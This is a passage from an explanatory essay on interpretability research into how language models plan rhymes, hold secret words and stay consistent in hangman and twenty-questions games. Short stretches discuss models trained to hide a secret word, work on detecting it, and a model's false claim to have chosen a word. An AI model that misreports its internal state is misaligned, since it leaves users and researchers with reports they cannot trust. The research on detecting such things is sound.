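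To find out which it did, the researchers used a second network that approximates Claude's computation with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered Sacramento, although Dallas was still in the question. If the answer had come entirely from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference. They also found signs of a direct link, so Claude seems to have used both routes at once.

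### A rhyme chosen before the line

The same study looked at how Claude writes rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reports that its researchers had expected Claude, which writes one word at a time, to more or less improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

They found a plan instead:

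1. The end of the first line activated features for words that rhyme with "grab it".
2. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, these features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The features for those words then influenced what Claude wrote, including the last word.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes two of the interventions. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", which makes sense as a hungry animal but doesn't rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both planned words and activated a feature for "green" at different points in the text. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break, several words before the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a new word at the planning point made the line end with that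 word 70% of the time.

The plan also affects the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 9B, when steered towards words ending in "-ight", is likely to choose different words earlier in the line so that the new ending fits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured how soon a steered line differed from the original. Steering changed the earlier words more than random variation did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

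Tests on other small models also failed to find a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activations changes it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) applied the stricter swapping test to models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. When he activated features for a particular word at the line break, the models usually wrote that word immediately and then rhymed as before. Jacopin treats these results as limiting the scope of the original finding, not refuting it, because Claude is far larger and he had to find the features in a different way.

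The evidence is incomplete even for Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plans. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### What a plan says about understanding

A program that chose each word only by how strongly it goes with the previous words would not be expected to prepare for a rhyme several words away. The rhyme experiments are therefore evidence against such simple association, at least in the larger models. They are also evidence for functional understanding, because the model fits the meaning of a line to a word it hasn't written yet. Association may still have suggested "rabbit", since rabbits and carrots often appear together and the word fits the rhyme.

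A similar experiment could test how a model chose the clue "Hogwarts, 3". If it chose the clue for SCHOOL, SPELL and LION, features for those words should be active before it writes the clue, and suppressing the features for LION should make it write a different clue or a smaller number. If it still wrote "Hogwarts, 3", that explanation of its choice would probably be wrong. Nobody seems to have published this test.

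Othello-GPT learned about a board from form alone, but it is only a limited reply to Bender and Koller because Othello is an unusually favourable case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a list of moves and the rules of the game together determine exactly one board. Text about rabbits doesn't determine what rabbits look or feel like in the same way. The dispute over whether an internal state that tracks a board is *about* the board is the same as the one over the Golden Gate Bridge pattern. Interventions measure only how one part of a computation affects another, so they can't settle that dispute or establish whether there is any experience.

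### Keeping a secret word

Some word games require a player to choose a word and keep it secret. Training can put such a word into a model's internal state. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced versions of Gemma 2 9B that each hint at one secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for the word in the activations of 21 such models, at points where the text didn't contain it. In 17 of them, the secret word was among the top four candidates for at least one pattern of activity that the original Gemma lacked.

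Hangman is harder because the host has to choose a word during the game. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a host that sees only the public conversation cannot do this. Suppose the guesser has found A and E, so the pattern is _A_E, and now asks for K. Let p be the probability that the host says yes.

- If the secret is CAKE, p must be 1.
- If the secret is GAME, p must be 0.

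The conversation so far is the same in both cases. A host with no other information must have the same p in both, so it can't be right in both.

The argument assumes that the secret could be either word. A host that always chose CAKE would pass, as would the Gemma models whose words were fixed by training, because they could work out the same word again on every turn. The proof therefore rules out only a host that varies its secret from game to game and remembers it without notes.

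To see what models do in practice, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the answers so far, including the revealed word. A consistent host should say yes only to that one. The table shows how often each model did this over 50 games:

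| Model | Conversation only | Earlier reasoning kept | Private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

When GPT-OSS 120B had only the conversation to work from, it often said yes to several words. A private scratchpad mostly solved this, provided that the software made the model update it every turn. Qwen3 32B was consistent in only 12% of games when it had to decide for itself when to write in the scratchpad. Ordinary chat products had the same problem in late 2025 because they discarded a model's private reasoning after each reply.

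### A changing secret or none at all

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a version of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten things and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which one it had chosen. The answer changed at least once in nearly all games. When the ten things were numbers, GPT-4o named a different target on 43% of turns, although its public answers never contradicted one another. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden goal drifts.

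*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the models had made no choice to drift from. Shkolnikov told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every game had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time. When he then asked what it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten options, so they can't all have been reports of an earlier choice. When the text named a particular secret instead, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

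The model seems to answer each question to suit the conversation so far and to pick a word only when someone asks for it, an explanation that fits the evidence better. A score that counts only contradictions can't reveal this. In the version of twenty questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the host loses if its answers rule out every word or contradict one another, so a host that never chose a word could still win.

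Written reasoning lets a model make its choice late and still answer correctly. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, told models to think of four numbers, then rearrange and discard them following a series of instructions that guarantees the last two numbers match. DeepSeek's V3 gave matching numbers in 4 of 150 attempts when it answered directly and in 48 when it reasoned step by step. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, succeeded every time. It had not chosen any numbers during the earlier turns, but it could choose some at the end and follow all the instructions in writing.

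These failures are weak evidence about whether a model understands the words it might have chosen. A person who forgot everything between turns and had only a transcript in which they said "I've thought of a word" couldn't host hangman either, however well they knew English, unless they had the word written down. The failures do show that a model's claim to have a word in mind can be false, so someone studying its understanding shouldn't rely on such claims without checking them.

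Contradictory answers are potentially more serious. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. They attribute this to the lack of a stored object, but their own control suggests that this was a small part of the problem. When every question included the name of the object, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games. Some comparisons are vague, and 250 questions leave many chances for error. But a model that is told the object and still answers that it is both larger than a car and smaller than a football has made a mistake about size, which remembering the object better wouldn't fix.
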